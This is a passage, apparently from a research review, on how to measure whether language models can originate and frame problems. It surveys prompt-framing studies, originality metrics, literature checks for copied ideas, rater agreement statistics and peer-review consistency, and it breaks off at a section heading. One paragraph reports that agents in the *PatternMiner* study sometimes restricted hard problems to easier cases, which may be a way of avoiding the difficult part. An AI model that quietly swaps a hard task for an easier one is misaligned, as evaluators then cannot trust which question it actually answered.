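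These procedures differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show which part made the difference. Yu and colleagues also varied parts of their own system across ten conditions, and none of the differences in methodological novelty remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. However, they compared the quality of the ideas, and two prompts could receive equal scores while steering a model toward quite different questions. Testing for leaks requires examining the questions themselves.

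### How wording changes the measured result

In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of tasks more systematically. They collected 81 short design briefs, such as an irrigation system or a way to promote diversity in a university, and made six more versions of each by adding an adjective that was traditional, atypical or surprising for the subject, and either positive or negative. They combined the resulting 567 briefs with 25 prompts: two plain controls, 19 that followed methods people use, such as brainstorming, and four new ones for language models.

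Five models, including GPT-4o, each answered three times, and a program scored the answers. It measured an idea's novelty as its semantic distance from the closest idea that the control prompts had produced for the brief without an adjective.

Adding surprising adjectives to the brief raised novelty, and negative ones raised it further. But an adjective changes the task, so we would expect the answers to differ from those to the plain brief even if they were no more inventive. The novelty measure also puts the control prompts at a disadvantage, because the ideas generated from them make up the reference set.

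The two control prompts averaged 0.468 and 0.474 for novelty. The highest average, 0.542, came from a version of TRIZ, a method that adapts solutions to similar problems in other fields. One of the new prompts for language models averaged 0.525 and scored highest on the five most novel ideas in each list. Carichon and colleagues suspect the gains come mainly from explicit requests for "wild" or "unconventional" ideas, since short prompts with such words often did better than elaborate methods. They inferred this from the best prompts and did not test the words separately.

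According to the main text, all the methods beat the control prompts, but the results in the appendix show little or no significant improvement for several of them. The four Design Thinking prompts, for example, averaged between 0.464 and 0.477. Design Thinking involves restating the problem before solving it, and telling models to do this made little difference to how novel their solutions were, though the researchers did not score the restated problems.

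The models kept producing similar ideas whichever prompt they received, and many of the ideas involved digital technology. People did not rate any of the ideas for usefulness. Every brief supplied the problem, so the study is about solving problems, not finding them. It still gives reason for caution in tests of framing, because a model told to be "wild" could easily look better at finding problems than one given a plain brief.

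### Asking models to invent problems

In an early experiment, reported in *The Task Task*, Chu, Hu and Ullman (2024) had people and GPT-4 design challenges for a game show rather than solve them. Crowdworkers gave GPT-4's challenges about the same scores as people's for creativity, originality, fun and difficulty. GPT-4's challenges tended to be shorter and to combine more distant concepts.

The brief is at about level 1, since it gives the setting but leaves the challenge open. GPT-4 is an old model, so the result is mainly of historical interest. A game-show challenge is also easier to invent than a research question, because it only has to be playable and entertaining. A good research question has to be unanswered, possible to answer, and worth the effort.

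Later work suggests that a model's problems can be rated highly even when they differ greatly in kind from the ones people choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 176 people and GPT-4o a list of objects in a room and asked for tasks to pass the time, each with a goal and a scoring system. Raters found GPT-4o's tasks more novel and more fun. But 74% of its tasks were mental or artistic, such as making music, and only 5% involved relaxation or household activities, compared with 32% of people's. When the list included another person, 58% of people's tasks had more than one player, against 24% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's prompt included participants' values and thinking styles, but its choices still did not resemble theirs.

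The raters saw all 575 human tasks but only the first task GPT-4o gave for each participant's profile, so the comparison of novelty and fun is not quite even. The list of objects also supplied some of the framing, since dice suggest a game. To vary this framing, the researchers removed seven entertaining items from some lists and replaced the person with a mannequin in others.

Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, tested a more practical kind of question. They took 293 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events, and had eight models propose a smaller question for each whose answer would help to settle the larger one. To judge whether a recession is coming, for example, a model might ask whether investment in data centers will fall in the next six months. The score depends on how far the market's probability moves once the answer to the smaller question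 is known:

score = p′ log₂(p′ / p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′) / (1 − p))

where p is the average probability in the 24 hours before the answer and p′ is the average in the 24 hours after it. A move from 50% to 70% scores about 0.12, while a move from 50% to 52% scores about 0.001.

Even the best models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, only narrowly beat a random-timing baseline. The scores correlated at 0.90 with general capability, which fits Herbert Simon's view that finding and solving problems involve the same processes. But eight models is a small sample, and every model started from a question someone else had asked.

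Models may also change a problem they are given. *PatternMiner* (2026) describes agents that worked on five problems from a survey of algebraic combinatorics and formulated and proved new conjectures related to four of them. The agents often shifted the question, revised conjectures after finding counterexamples, or restricted a hard problem to easier cases. Such changes can be good judgment or a way of avoiding the difficult part. An evaluator should therefore record which question the model answered, even when the brief supplied one.

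### Helping designers see a problem differently

Reframing means taking a stated problem and defining it differently. If employees complain about slow elevators, for example, a designer might decide that the problem is the boring wait and improve the waiting area. In *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing*, Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o helps people reframe problems.

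They recruited 456 people online and kept 280 with design backgrounds after quality checks. Each received one of three problems, such as a growing office whose staff can no longer agree on where to eat lunch together. One group worked without GPT-4o. A second pressed a button to have it generate new framings, a third used it to work through a nine-step reframing method, and a fourth chatted with it freely. Everyone wrote their framings in the same sentence pattern, which gave the original problem, a new way of seeing it, and a direction for solutions.

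Fifteen participants who had done well on a quiz about reframing then rated other people's framings for novelty and usefulness. Neither rating differed significantly between designers who used GPT-4o and those who did not, or among the four groups. The model also made no significant difference to designers' sense of ownership.

Among designers who used GPT-4o, those with higher quiz scores produced framings that were 12.5% more novel. Shin and colleagues conclude that the model widened the gap between experts and novices. Their conclusion is uncertain because 218 designers used the model and only 62 worked alone, so a gap of the same size could have existed among those working alone without reaching statistical significance.

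The main result has weaknesses too. Each rater judged 36 framings, but the average framing had fewer than two ratings, and such noisy scores can hide real differences. The researchers designed the study to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed small ones. They also excluded people in the GPT-4o groups who had not used the model, with no equivalent exclusion for the group working alone, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

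Even a more precise null result would be weak evidence about what GPT-4o can do alone, because no group's framings came unedited from the model. Designers decided what to keep, change or ignore. The model may have offered poor framings, good ones that designers passed over, or ones they would have thought of anyway. Of the 218 designers who used it, 31 complained that its ideas weren't novel, which supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the others. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need experts to rate all the model's suggestions, including those that designers rejected.

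### Does every prompt frame something?

The main objection to these tests is that a prompt always contains some framing. "Do a piece of research in ecology" names a field, and the word "research" implies a question, some evidence and a written result. Training adds more framing, because it exposes the model to many ecology papers and teaches it what sort of answer people like. If the model proposes a study of song pitch in great tits, it may be repeating a question from its training data.

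People don't start from nothing either. The Chicago art students had an art education, a table of objects and a request for a still life, yet some explored the possibilities much more than others. An evaluator can vary how much of the framing a prompt supplies, report exactly what each version contains, and measure how the results change.

In *EnigmaForge*, Eisner (2026) hid logic puzzles in fictional documents such as letters and receipts. Each puzzle came in three versions: one with the question stated, one with the facts and rules in formal notation, and one with no stated question. To succeed, a model had to recover every fact and take the action that the rules in the documents required. Most of the 25 models did better when given the question, typically by 9 to 37 percentage points, but it made no difference to Grok-4.6, and GPT-6 Sol did 14 points worse. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked second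 for recovering facts across all versions but fourteenth for success without a stated question, so its score on an ordinary test would have been a poor guide to its success on that version.

These differences don't measure the ability to originate a problem, because Eisner had planted one with a single correct solution. Even the version without a question indicated that there was something to figure out. Each model ran with only one prompt and one setting, so it isn't clear how stable the differences are.

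Varying the specification level also doesn't show whether a model's question came from its training data. Evaluators can reduce the risk that it did by using material newer than the model, or by comparing the model's proposals with papers published after its training ended.

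## Scoring how original an answer is

An answer is original only relative to a comparison set. A question about city noise and birdsong may be new among the answers to a test even though several published papers have already asked it. Evaluators usually compare an answer with the other answers in the sample, text from the web, the model's training data, or the research literature.

The right set of work to compare an answer with depends on the purpose. Someone choosing among ten proposals needs to know how they differ from one another. Before spending two years on a question, a researcher needs to know whether the literature already answers it. Comparing a model's answer with its training data would show whether the model is repeating that data, but few developers publish theirs, so evaluators mostly use public collections of text instead.

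### Scoring a single answer

The simplest metric is a rarity count:

rarity = 1 − (matching answers in the comparison set) / (all answers in the comparison set)

For example, in *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) asked eight people to name a winner of the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize. Two named Maryam Mirzakhani, so the rarity of that answer among people is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. GPT-4o named her in four of the five answers that the paper prints, so the rarity of that answer among those five is 1 − 4/5, or 0.2.

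Scoring originality by how rare an answer is rewards nonsense, because nobody else gives the same nonsensical answer. The score also depends on which answers the scorer treats as the same. If ten people suggest using a brick as a doorstop and an eleventh suggests holding a door open with it, a careless scorer will count the eleventh answer as rare.

Embedding distance removes the need to decide what matches. A common version, which Carichon and colleagues used for design ideas, is the distance to the closest text in the comparison set:

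originality = minⱼ (1 − cos(**x**, **r**ⱼ))

where **x** is the answer's vector and **r**ⱼ is the vector of comparison text j. Suppose the answer's cosines with three earlier answers are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The closest is only 0.1 away, so the answer looks derivative. Averaging the three distances gives 0.4, which makes the same answer look fairly original. A more serious weakness is that texts on one subject in one format have similar vectors even when they make different points.

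The Creativity Index measures how much of a text's wording already exists elsewhere. A program looks for sequences of words from the text in a large collection, then calculates

Creativity Index = 1 / (b − a + 1) × Σ U(L), for L from a to b

where U(L) is the share of words that are not part of any matching sequence of L words or more. Suppose that a 20-word text contains one copied run of six words. U(5) and U(6) are both 14/20, or 0.7, and U(7) is 1, because no run of seven words matches. The index is 0.8 if L runs from 5 to 7, but 0.91 if it runs from 5 to 11. An old idea in fresh words gets a perfect score.

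Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where N is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to word i after reading the words before it. If three words had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. The comparison set here is the model's training data, in compressed form. Shuffling a sentence's words would raise its perplexity without improving the idea.

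### Whether these metrics match people's judgments

In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested several metrics on three pairs of datasets, with one dataset in each pair more creative than the other. They compared 150 story plots by people with 150 by language models, 573 unconventional solutions to practical problems with conventional ones, and 513 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference with 513 rejected ones. They grouped the papers by reviewers' scores for soundness and presentation, so that differences in originality would stand out.

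The table gives the averages, with the supposedly more creative half first. Sentence patterns are common sequences of parts of speech, such as article, noun, verb. Concept distance is the average embedding distance between five main concepts that a model extracted from each text. Lu and colleagues tried this measure on only 30 texts from each half.

| Metric | More original if | Stories: human / model | Solutions: unconventional / conventional | Papers: accepted / rejected |
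|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity Index | Higher | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Perplexity | Higher | 7.03 / 7.36 | 13.98 / 14.11 | 8.62 / 8.50 |
| Texts with a common sentence pattern | Lower | 77.3% / 96.7% | 38.7% / 31.9% | 54.6% / 63.2% |
| Model judge's rating | Higher | 2.69 / 2.02 | 3.02 / 2.60 | 2.84 / 2.85 |
| Concept distance | Higher | 0.447 / 0.421 | 0.402 / 0.402 | 0.420 / 0.435 |

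No metric clearly separated the two halves in all three areas, and the metrics sometimes gave conflicting results about which half was more original. People's stories scored as more original on the Creativity Index, while the models' stories scored as slightly more original on perplexity. Perplexity scores varied so much within each half (a standard deviation of about 4 for stories) that the differences between the averages mean little. For papers, the highest correlation between a model judge's ratings and the reviewers' scores was 0.234, for a paper's contribution.

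Even the Creativity Index's success on stories depends on how evaluators set it up. The gap between human and model stories was 0.19 for sequences of 5 to 7 words but 0.09 for sequences of 5 to 11 words. With a different text collection, the 0.09 gap shrank to 0.05.

The labels are also questionable. Lu and colleagues counted every human story as creative and every model story as uncreative, so a metric could succeed by detecting machine-written prose. A conference can reject an original paper for many reasons. When annotators picked the more creative of two examples, they agreed with the labels only 73% of the time. Even a perfect measure of originality would therefore have scored imperfectly on this test, though probably better than these metrics did on solutions and papers.

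### Searching the literature for prior work

For research ideas, the obvious check is to look for papers that already contain them. An automated search has to retrieve the right paper and then recognize the resemblance, so

chance of catching a copy = chance of retrieving the source × chance of recognizing it once retrieved

Suppose 24 of 100 proposals closely follow an earlier paper. If a search retrieves the source 60% of the time and a model recognizes the match in 70% of those cases, this filter catches 42% of the copies, or about 10. The other 14 make up about 15% of the proposals that pass, even if the filter never rejects an original one.

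Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, had 13 experts in language processing look for uncredited sources behind 50 research documents written by language models. These were 36 new proposals generated with an earlier study's method, four examples published in that study, and ten papers by The AI Scientist. The experts rated each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers point by point). A 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier works.

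Gupta and Pruthi checked ratings of 4 and 5 by writing to the researchers who wrote the suspected sources. They confirmed a rating of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%), or 18 (36%) if cases they could not confirm are included. The confirmed cases included two of the four published proposals and three of the ten AI Scientist papers.

The system that generated the new proposals included a literature filter. It searched a database of papers for up to ten rounds, selected the ten most similar to the proposal, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the proposal with each one. The filter removed only about 1% of proposals and passed documents that the experts later rated 5. In the earlier study that introduced the system, experts judged its proposals more novel than people's. Those experts were rating the ideas rather than searching for sources, so their ratings may partly reflect which papers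 they knew.

The 24% figure could be too low because the experts had limited time to search. But all 50 documents came from models, so it isn't clear how many human proposals would have received the same ratings from readers told to assume plagiarism. The rate may not apply to current models, which are far ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that wrote the new proposals.

### From one answer to many

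Suppose 100 people each suggest one question about noise and birdsong, and 100 users each ask a model for one. The numbers below are invented, and rarity is relative to the human answers.

| Source | Answers | Different questions | Rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with common questions | 70 | 10, each from 7 people | 0.93 |
| People with less common questions | 10 | 5, each from 2 people | 0.98 |
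| People with questions nobody else asked | 20 | 20 | 0.99 |
| Model | 100 | 3, all among the 5 less common questions | 0.98 |

Each of the model's answers is rarer than those of 70 people, and its average score is higher (0.98 compared with 0.947). But the people produce 35 different questions and the model only three. Averaging the scores of individual answers would not show this difference.

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang and colleagues treated two answers as different if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story with the same plot and new character names is not a new answer by this definition. The researchers labeled 1,000 pairs of answers this way and used them to train a classifier, which sorts a model's answers into groups. The number of groups among k answers is called distinct_k.

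A second score also takes quality into account:

utility_k = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σᵢ pⁱ⁻¹ × nᵢ × uᵢ

where uᵢ is the quality of answer i from 1 to 10, nᵢ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one, and p is the chance that the user asks for another answer, set at 0.8. Suppose that a model gives three answers worth 8, 8 and 6, and the second repeats the first. Its utility is 0.41 × (8 + 0 + 0.64 × 6), or about 4.9. Three different answers worth 6 each would score 6, despite their lower average quality.

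GPT-4o averaged 2.88 different answers out of ten across 1,100 prompts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. The much smaller Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.74, but its utility was lower than GPT-4o's (2.81 compared with 3.27), so many of its extra answers were probably poor. These models date from 2024 and early 2025.

On 100 of the prompts, Zhang and colleagues compared three models with the eight people. Telling a model to be unique made its answers only a little more varied. When a model was given its previous answers and told to give a different one, its answers were about as varied as the people's, but this works only within a single conversation.

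### Do different models give the same answers?

Using several models adds variety only if their answers differ from one another. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* with 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations. Each model answered each request 50 times. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

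For comparison, random pairs of answers to different requests had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these pairs share no subject or format, so almost any two sensible answers to the same request would seem similar in comparison. They used Jiang and colleagues' data to measure a stricter baseline, the similarity between answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

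Much, but not all, of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request. With a sampling method intended to increase variety, 61.2% of Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs had a similarity above 0.8, about two to three times the rate among pairs with different ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model record what each metaphor compared time to. In 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. This contradicts the claim of two main clusters, but it also means one idea was even more dominant than that claim implied. However, time is an atypical subject, since its answers were among the least varied of 12 topics in a new test of 15 models.

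Neither paper shows whether people's answers would be more varied. A river is a very old metaphor for time, so people might choose it often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but discarded them because they suspected language models had written most of them.

### What kinds of research idea models propose

Embeddings show that answers are similar without showing what they have in common. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) sorted ideas into categories instead. They had a language model summarize the idea in each of 11,683 papers from three machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*, and identify the earlier papers that had probably inspired it. Nine models then received the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and proposed their own ideas.

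Each idea received one label for its motivation and one for its method. A motivation could be a contradiction, a missing explanation, an assumption that is too narrow, missing evidence, separate lines of work that need connecting, a risk of failure, or a shortage of resources. A method could combine existing work, extend its scope, make it more reliable, derive something formally, map a phenomenon empirically, build something, or search for a better solution. The motivation label is closer to framing because it records why a question seemed worth asking.

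To compare people with a model, Chen and colleagues calculated the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ × Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|, summed over all categories c

where P(c) and Q(c) are the shares of human and model ideas in category c. The result is the share of the model's ideas that would have to change category to match the human distribution. For motivations, it ranged from 0.348 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.521 for GPT-OSS-120B.

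Most of the difference comes from one category, connecting separate lines of work, which motivated 12.1% of human ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of ideas from the models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's share was 40 percentage points above the human share, which accounts for nearly all of its distance of 0.40. Missing explanations motivated another 26% of its ideas, leaving only about a fifth for the other five categories. Combining existing work was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models'.

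The same tendency appeared in the wording. When Chen and colleagues reduced each idea to one sentence, "integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of ideas from two of the models, compared with 2.35% of human ones. People more often proposed replacing a component or separating two mechanisms. With extended reasoning turned on, connecting motivations became more common in both models tested, rising from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

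The task encouraged such ideas, because a model that receives about six papers and must propose one coherent idea will naturally try to connect them. A more neutral prompt lowered Qwen3-8B's share only slightly and raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's, but it still required a single idea based on several papers. The human authors had also read far more than those papers.

The comparison is also between models' first proposals and people's finished work. A project that begins as a plan to combine two methods may end as a paper about why one of them fails, and reviewers may reject papers that only combine methods. To measure how much of the gap these effects explain, researchers would need people's first proposals based on the same papers. The results still show that these models, used in this way, repeatedly give the same kind of reason for doing research.

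### New framing or new wording?

A good metric of originality should score a different question above a reworded version of a published one. For example, the published question might be "Do individual great tits raise their pitch in noise?" A reworded version could be "When traffic gets louder, does the same small songbird switch to higher notes?" A different question would be "Do great tits with low voices lose their territories in noise?" An evaluator could write a few hundred such sets and count how often a metric scores the different question higher, with 50% expected from guessing.

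The Creativity Index would probably wrongly rate the reworded question as new, since it shares almost no word sequences with the original. Embeddings handle synonyms better, but the different question is also about great tits in noise, so its vector would still be close to the original's.

Schaeffer and colleagues came close to this test when they checked how well cosine similarity identifies pairs of answers that share an idea. A pair that shared an idea had a higher similarity than a pair that didn't about 73% of the time. That is better than guessing but not reliable enough for judging individual answers.

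They also found that the spread of embeddings can grow without a clear increase in ideas. Asking models to write metaphors as a poet known for startling imagery raised the effective number of directions in which the embeddings vary, a measure of spread, from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be chance. (This number is exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each idea's share of the answers, so two equally common ideas count as 2 and a 90–10 split as about 1.4.) But many of the new answers were hard to classify, so the count may have missed some ideas.

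The results for practical solutions in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* support the same conclusion. Lu and colleagues rewrote the conventional and unconventional solutions in a consistent style, so differences in style could not help separate them. The Creativity Index differed by only 0.01 between the two groups, and concept distance did not differ at all.

A classifier that seems to recognize human ideas may be relying on style. Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025), in *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*, trained classifiers to tell human solutions to research problems from models' solutions. The best classifier's F1 score, an accuracy measure that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 92.3 out of 100 after a first round of summarizing to 63.2 after four more rounds of rewording. Some of the drop may reflect lost content, since several rewordings shortened or simplified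 the ideas.

The *NoveltyBench* classifier comes closer, because superficial differences didn't count in its training labels. Its accuracy on new pairs was 79% according to the main text and 71% according to the appendix. But it only detects whether two answers differ from each other, and both could be old. The categories in Chen and colleagues' study also don't depend on wording, but a new question and an old one can belong to the same category.

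An expert who searches the literature can recognize an old question in new words, but none of these metrics can do so reliably. Gupta and Pruthi's experts compared methods, so they could still have judged a proposal original if it borrowed its question but supplied its own method. To test framing, the experts would need to compare the question, its terms and the standard for an answer with earlier work, ignoring the method.

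## Collecting human ratings and checking that raters agree

Automatic metrics often fail to distinguish a new question from a reworded old one, so evaluators usually ask people to judge originality. Because people disagree, evaluators also have to measure how much the raters agree and find out what they are agreeing about.

### The Consensual Assessment Technique

The psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced the standard method, the Consensual Assessment Technique, in 1982. It avoids defining creativity. Amabile held that experts in a field share an unspoken sense of what is creative in it, so a work is creative to the extent that suitable judges independently agree that it is. Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A Scattered CAT*, review the procedure, which works like this:

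1. Collect works that respond to the same task or a similar one, such as 40 research questions about city noise and birdsong.
2. Recruit judges who know the field, at least at the level of the works. Five to ten is a common recommendation, though some studies have used two.
3. Have the judges rate the works alone, without training, discussion or a definition of creativity.
4. Give each judge the works in a different random order, so that fatigue doesn't always affect the same ones.
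5. Tell the judges to compare the works with one another, not with the best in the field.
6. If the task is new, collect separate ratings of technical execution and aesthetic appeal, and check statistically that the creativity ratings are distinct from them.
7. Calculate how well the judges agree. If reliability is at least about 0.70, average their ratings.

Relative rating makes scores hard to compare between batches, because the best question in a weak batch may get the top mark. An evaluator who wants to compare this year's model with last year's should put both models' questions in one batch. Raters also find it harder to compare questions with each other as the batch grows. Cseh and Jeffries describe one data set in which each judge apparently gave 3,564 ratings.

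The method assumes that experts are, for the time being, the final authority on what is creative in their field. This is a strong assumption for research questions, because experts can share tastes and blind spots, and a question that breaks with the field's habits may look like a mistake to all of them. The University of Kansas's *Study finds common creativity assessment in education may not be completely valid* describes a review by Long and Wang. The review found that most studies of the method had focused on the judges' reliability, which is not enough to establish validity.

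### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. It misleads when one answer is much more common than the other, because two raters who nearly always say no will usually agree by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater says yes. Suppose two raters each approve 50 of 100 questions and give the same verdict on 90. Chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is 0.8. If each approves only ten questions and they still agree on 90, kappa is 0.44, because only five questions have the approval of both. Kappa can mislead on a rating scale, where the ordinary version treats a 4 and a 5 as just as far apart as a 1 and a 5. Weighted versions fix this.

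The intraclass correlation, or ICC, suits numerical ratings. In its simplest form it is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences among the works:

ICC = V(works) / (V(works) + V(everything else))

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is sensitive to the choice of works. A panel that can't reliably rank ten good questions will get a much higher ICC if the evaluator adds ten terrible ones. The ICC also has several versions, some for a single rater's scores and some for the average across raters, and many researchers don't report which they used.

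Studies that use Amabile's technique most often report Cronbach's alpha:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − Σ sᵢ² / s²)

where k is the number of judges, sᵢ² is the variance of judge i's ratings, and s² is the variance of the works' total ratings. Alpha ignores constant differences between judges. If one judge rates three questions 1, 2 and 3 and another rates them 3, 4 and 5, percentage agreement is zero but alpha is a perfect 1. A version of the ICC that counts such differences gives 0.33. Alpha is fine for ranking the questions, but the ICC is better if the evaluator plans to fund every question that scores at least 3.

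### What averaging can fix

Alpha also rises with the number of judges, even if each of them is unreliable. The Spearman-Brown formula shows by how much:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the reliability of one rater and R is the reliability of the average of k raters. If r is 0.30, five raters give 1.5 / 2.2, or 0.68, and ten give 3 / 3.7, or 0.81. Of one rater's variation, 30% reflects something all the raters respond to and 70% is particular to that rater. Averaging five raters leaves the shared 30 parts intact and divides the other 70 by five, and 30 / (30 + 14) is again 0.68. The Chicago art judges' reliability for originality rose from one judge to five almost exactly as the formula predicts.

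The shared part can include bias. If every rater slightly prefers longer texts, that preference counts toward the 30%, and averaging ratings from more people only measures it more precisely.

The formula also assumes that raters make independent errors. Ten colleagues who have discussed the questions with each other provide less information than ten independent raters, even if they agree closely.

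### Experts and novices

Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) report in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* that expert panels usually reach a reliability above 0.70 and often above 0.90. To test whether novices could replace experts, they had ten published poets and 106 students rate the creativity of 205 short science-fiction poems.

The students' alpha was higher than the poets' (0.94 versus 0.83) only because there were ten times as many students. Adjusted to ten raters, the students' alpha fell to 0.58. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.33 for one poet and about 0.12 for one student, so it would take roughly 35 students to match ten poets.

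However, adding more students would not have reproduced the poets' opinions. The two groups' average ratings correlated at only 0.22, or 0.24 after correcting for the unreliability of both panels. The students' shared judgments mostly reflected something other than what the poets meant by creativity.

Poetry may be an unusually hard case. Cseh and Jeffries cite one study in which novices and critics rated films very similarly, and another in which people with intermediate expertise could replace experts in rating writing but not engineering design. Research questions are probably closer to engineering design, because a reader needs to know the field to judge whether a question is new or answerable.

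### Expert ratings of machine writing

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Torrance Test for Creative Writing, an early attempt to make human ratings more systematic. Eight writers and writing teachers proposed 126 criteria, which the researchers reduced to 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ending feels earned and whether the story avoids clichés. Ten other experts then applied the tests to 48 stories, with three experts rating each story. Twelve stories came from *The New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote 12 more from one-sentence summaries of those stories' plots.

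The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, compared with 8.7% for GPT-3.5, 27.9% for GPT-4 and 30.0% for Claude. These models are more than three years old, so the gap is now of historical interest and the agreement figures are more useful. Kappa for individual tests ranged from 0.27 for coherence to 0.66 for originality of theme and averaged 0.41, while experts' totals for each story correlated 0.69. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore recommend using all 14 tests together. But the sample mixed stories by celebrated authors with weak ones by early models, which makes it easier to agree on totals. Raters would probably agree less about 48 stories of similar quality.

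Later studies compared experts with ordinary readers. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, collected five-sentence stories from 60 people and 60 models. Two graduate students with creative writing experience were the experts, and 96 people recruited online also rated some of the stories. On a five-point creativity scale, the experts rated the human stories 1.25 points higher than the models' stories, while the online raters rated the models' stories 1.19 points higher.

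*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports a similar split between 28 readers with graduate training in writing and 516 other college-educated readers. When models worked from instructions and examples in a prompt, the trained readers' odds of choosing the human text were about six times their odds of choosing the model's for style, and about eight times for quality. The other readers had no clear preference on style and favored the models' text on quality. The title refers to a different condition, in which the models were trained on copyrighted books.

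| Study | What raters judged | Statistic | Experts | Other raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and colleagues | Creativity of poems | Alpha, adjusted to ten raters | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Ismayilzada and colleagues | Several qualities of short stories | ICC | 0.62 to 0.90 | 0.43 to 0.71 |
| *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* | Match to an author's style | Kappa | 0.58 | 0.10 |
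| *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* | Writing quality | Kappa | 0.41 | 0.08 |

The rows use different statistics, so comparisons are mainly useful within a row. Experts agree more in every row, but this does not settle whose preference is right. In Ismayilzada and colleagues' study, the experts correctly guessed whether a person or a model had written a story 94% of the time, so hiding the author's identity achieved little. Some of the experts' low ratings may reflect a dislike of machine writing.

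### How well scientific reviewers agree

The best evidence on whether reviewers agree about research comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Cortes and Lawrence ran its review process in 2014 and sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees, which disagreed about accepting 43 (25.9%) of the 166 papers that completed the process (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2021 conference with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 203, or 23.0% (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023).

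The two committees agreed on 77% of the papers. Because most papers are rejected, random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 64.9% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.35. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The two committees agreed even less about the best papers. One chose 29 papers for a talk or other special recognition and the other chose 25, with only three in common, which was 8% better than chance. This matters when testing whether a model ever has an outstanding idea, because one panel's favorite may not be another's.

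The 23.0% figure falls to 16.0% if near misses count as agreement. The experiment also counted as agreement 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews, and excluding these raises the figure to 26.6%. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimated the same quantity for ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, by using public scores from 2017 to 2025 to simulate second committees. The estimates ranged from 20% to 25%, with no robust trend. They may be a little low, since the method gave 21.9% when tested against the NeurIPS figure of 26.6%.

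Cortes and Lawrence also split the 2014 scores into three parts: the quality that reviewers agreed on, each reviewer's general leniency, and each reviewer's own opinion of the paper. With leniency removed, shared quality and individual opinion contributed about equally, so one reviewer's reliability was about 0.50. For three independent reviewers, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a reliability of 0.75, but the two committees' average scores correlated at only 0.55.

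One likely reason is that reviewers on the same committee influence each other. Huang points out that when discussion brings scores together, the result can look like agreement about quality in a statistical model. In 2021, discussion barely changed the correlation between the two committees' average scores, which was 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews and 0.586 after discussion. Evaluators who let raters confer should therefore check agreement between separate panels, not just within one.

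Among 414 papers accepted in 2014, review scores had almost no correlation (0.05) with citations seven years later. Accepted papers have a narrow range of scores, which lowers any correlation, and citations are a rough measure of worth. But among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones.

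### Do raters separate framing from execution?

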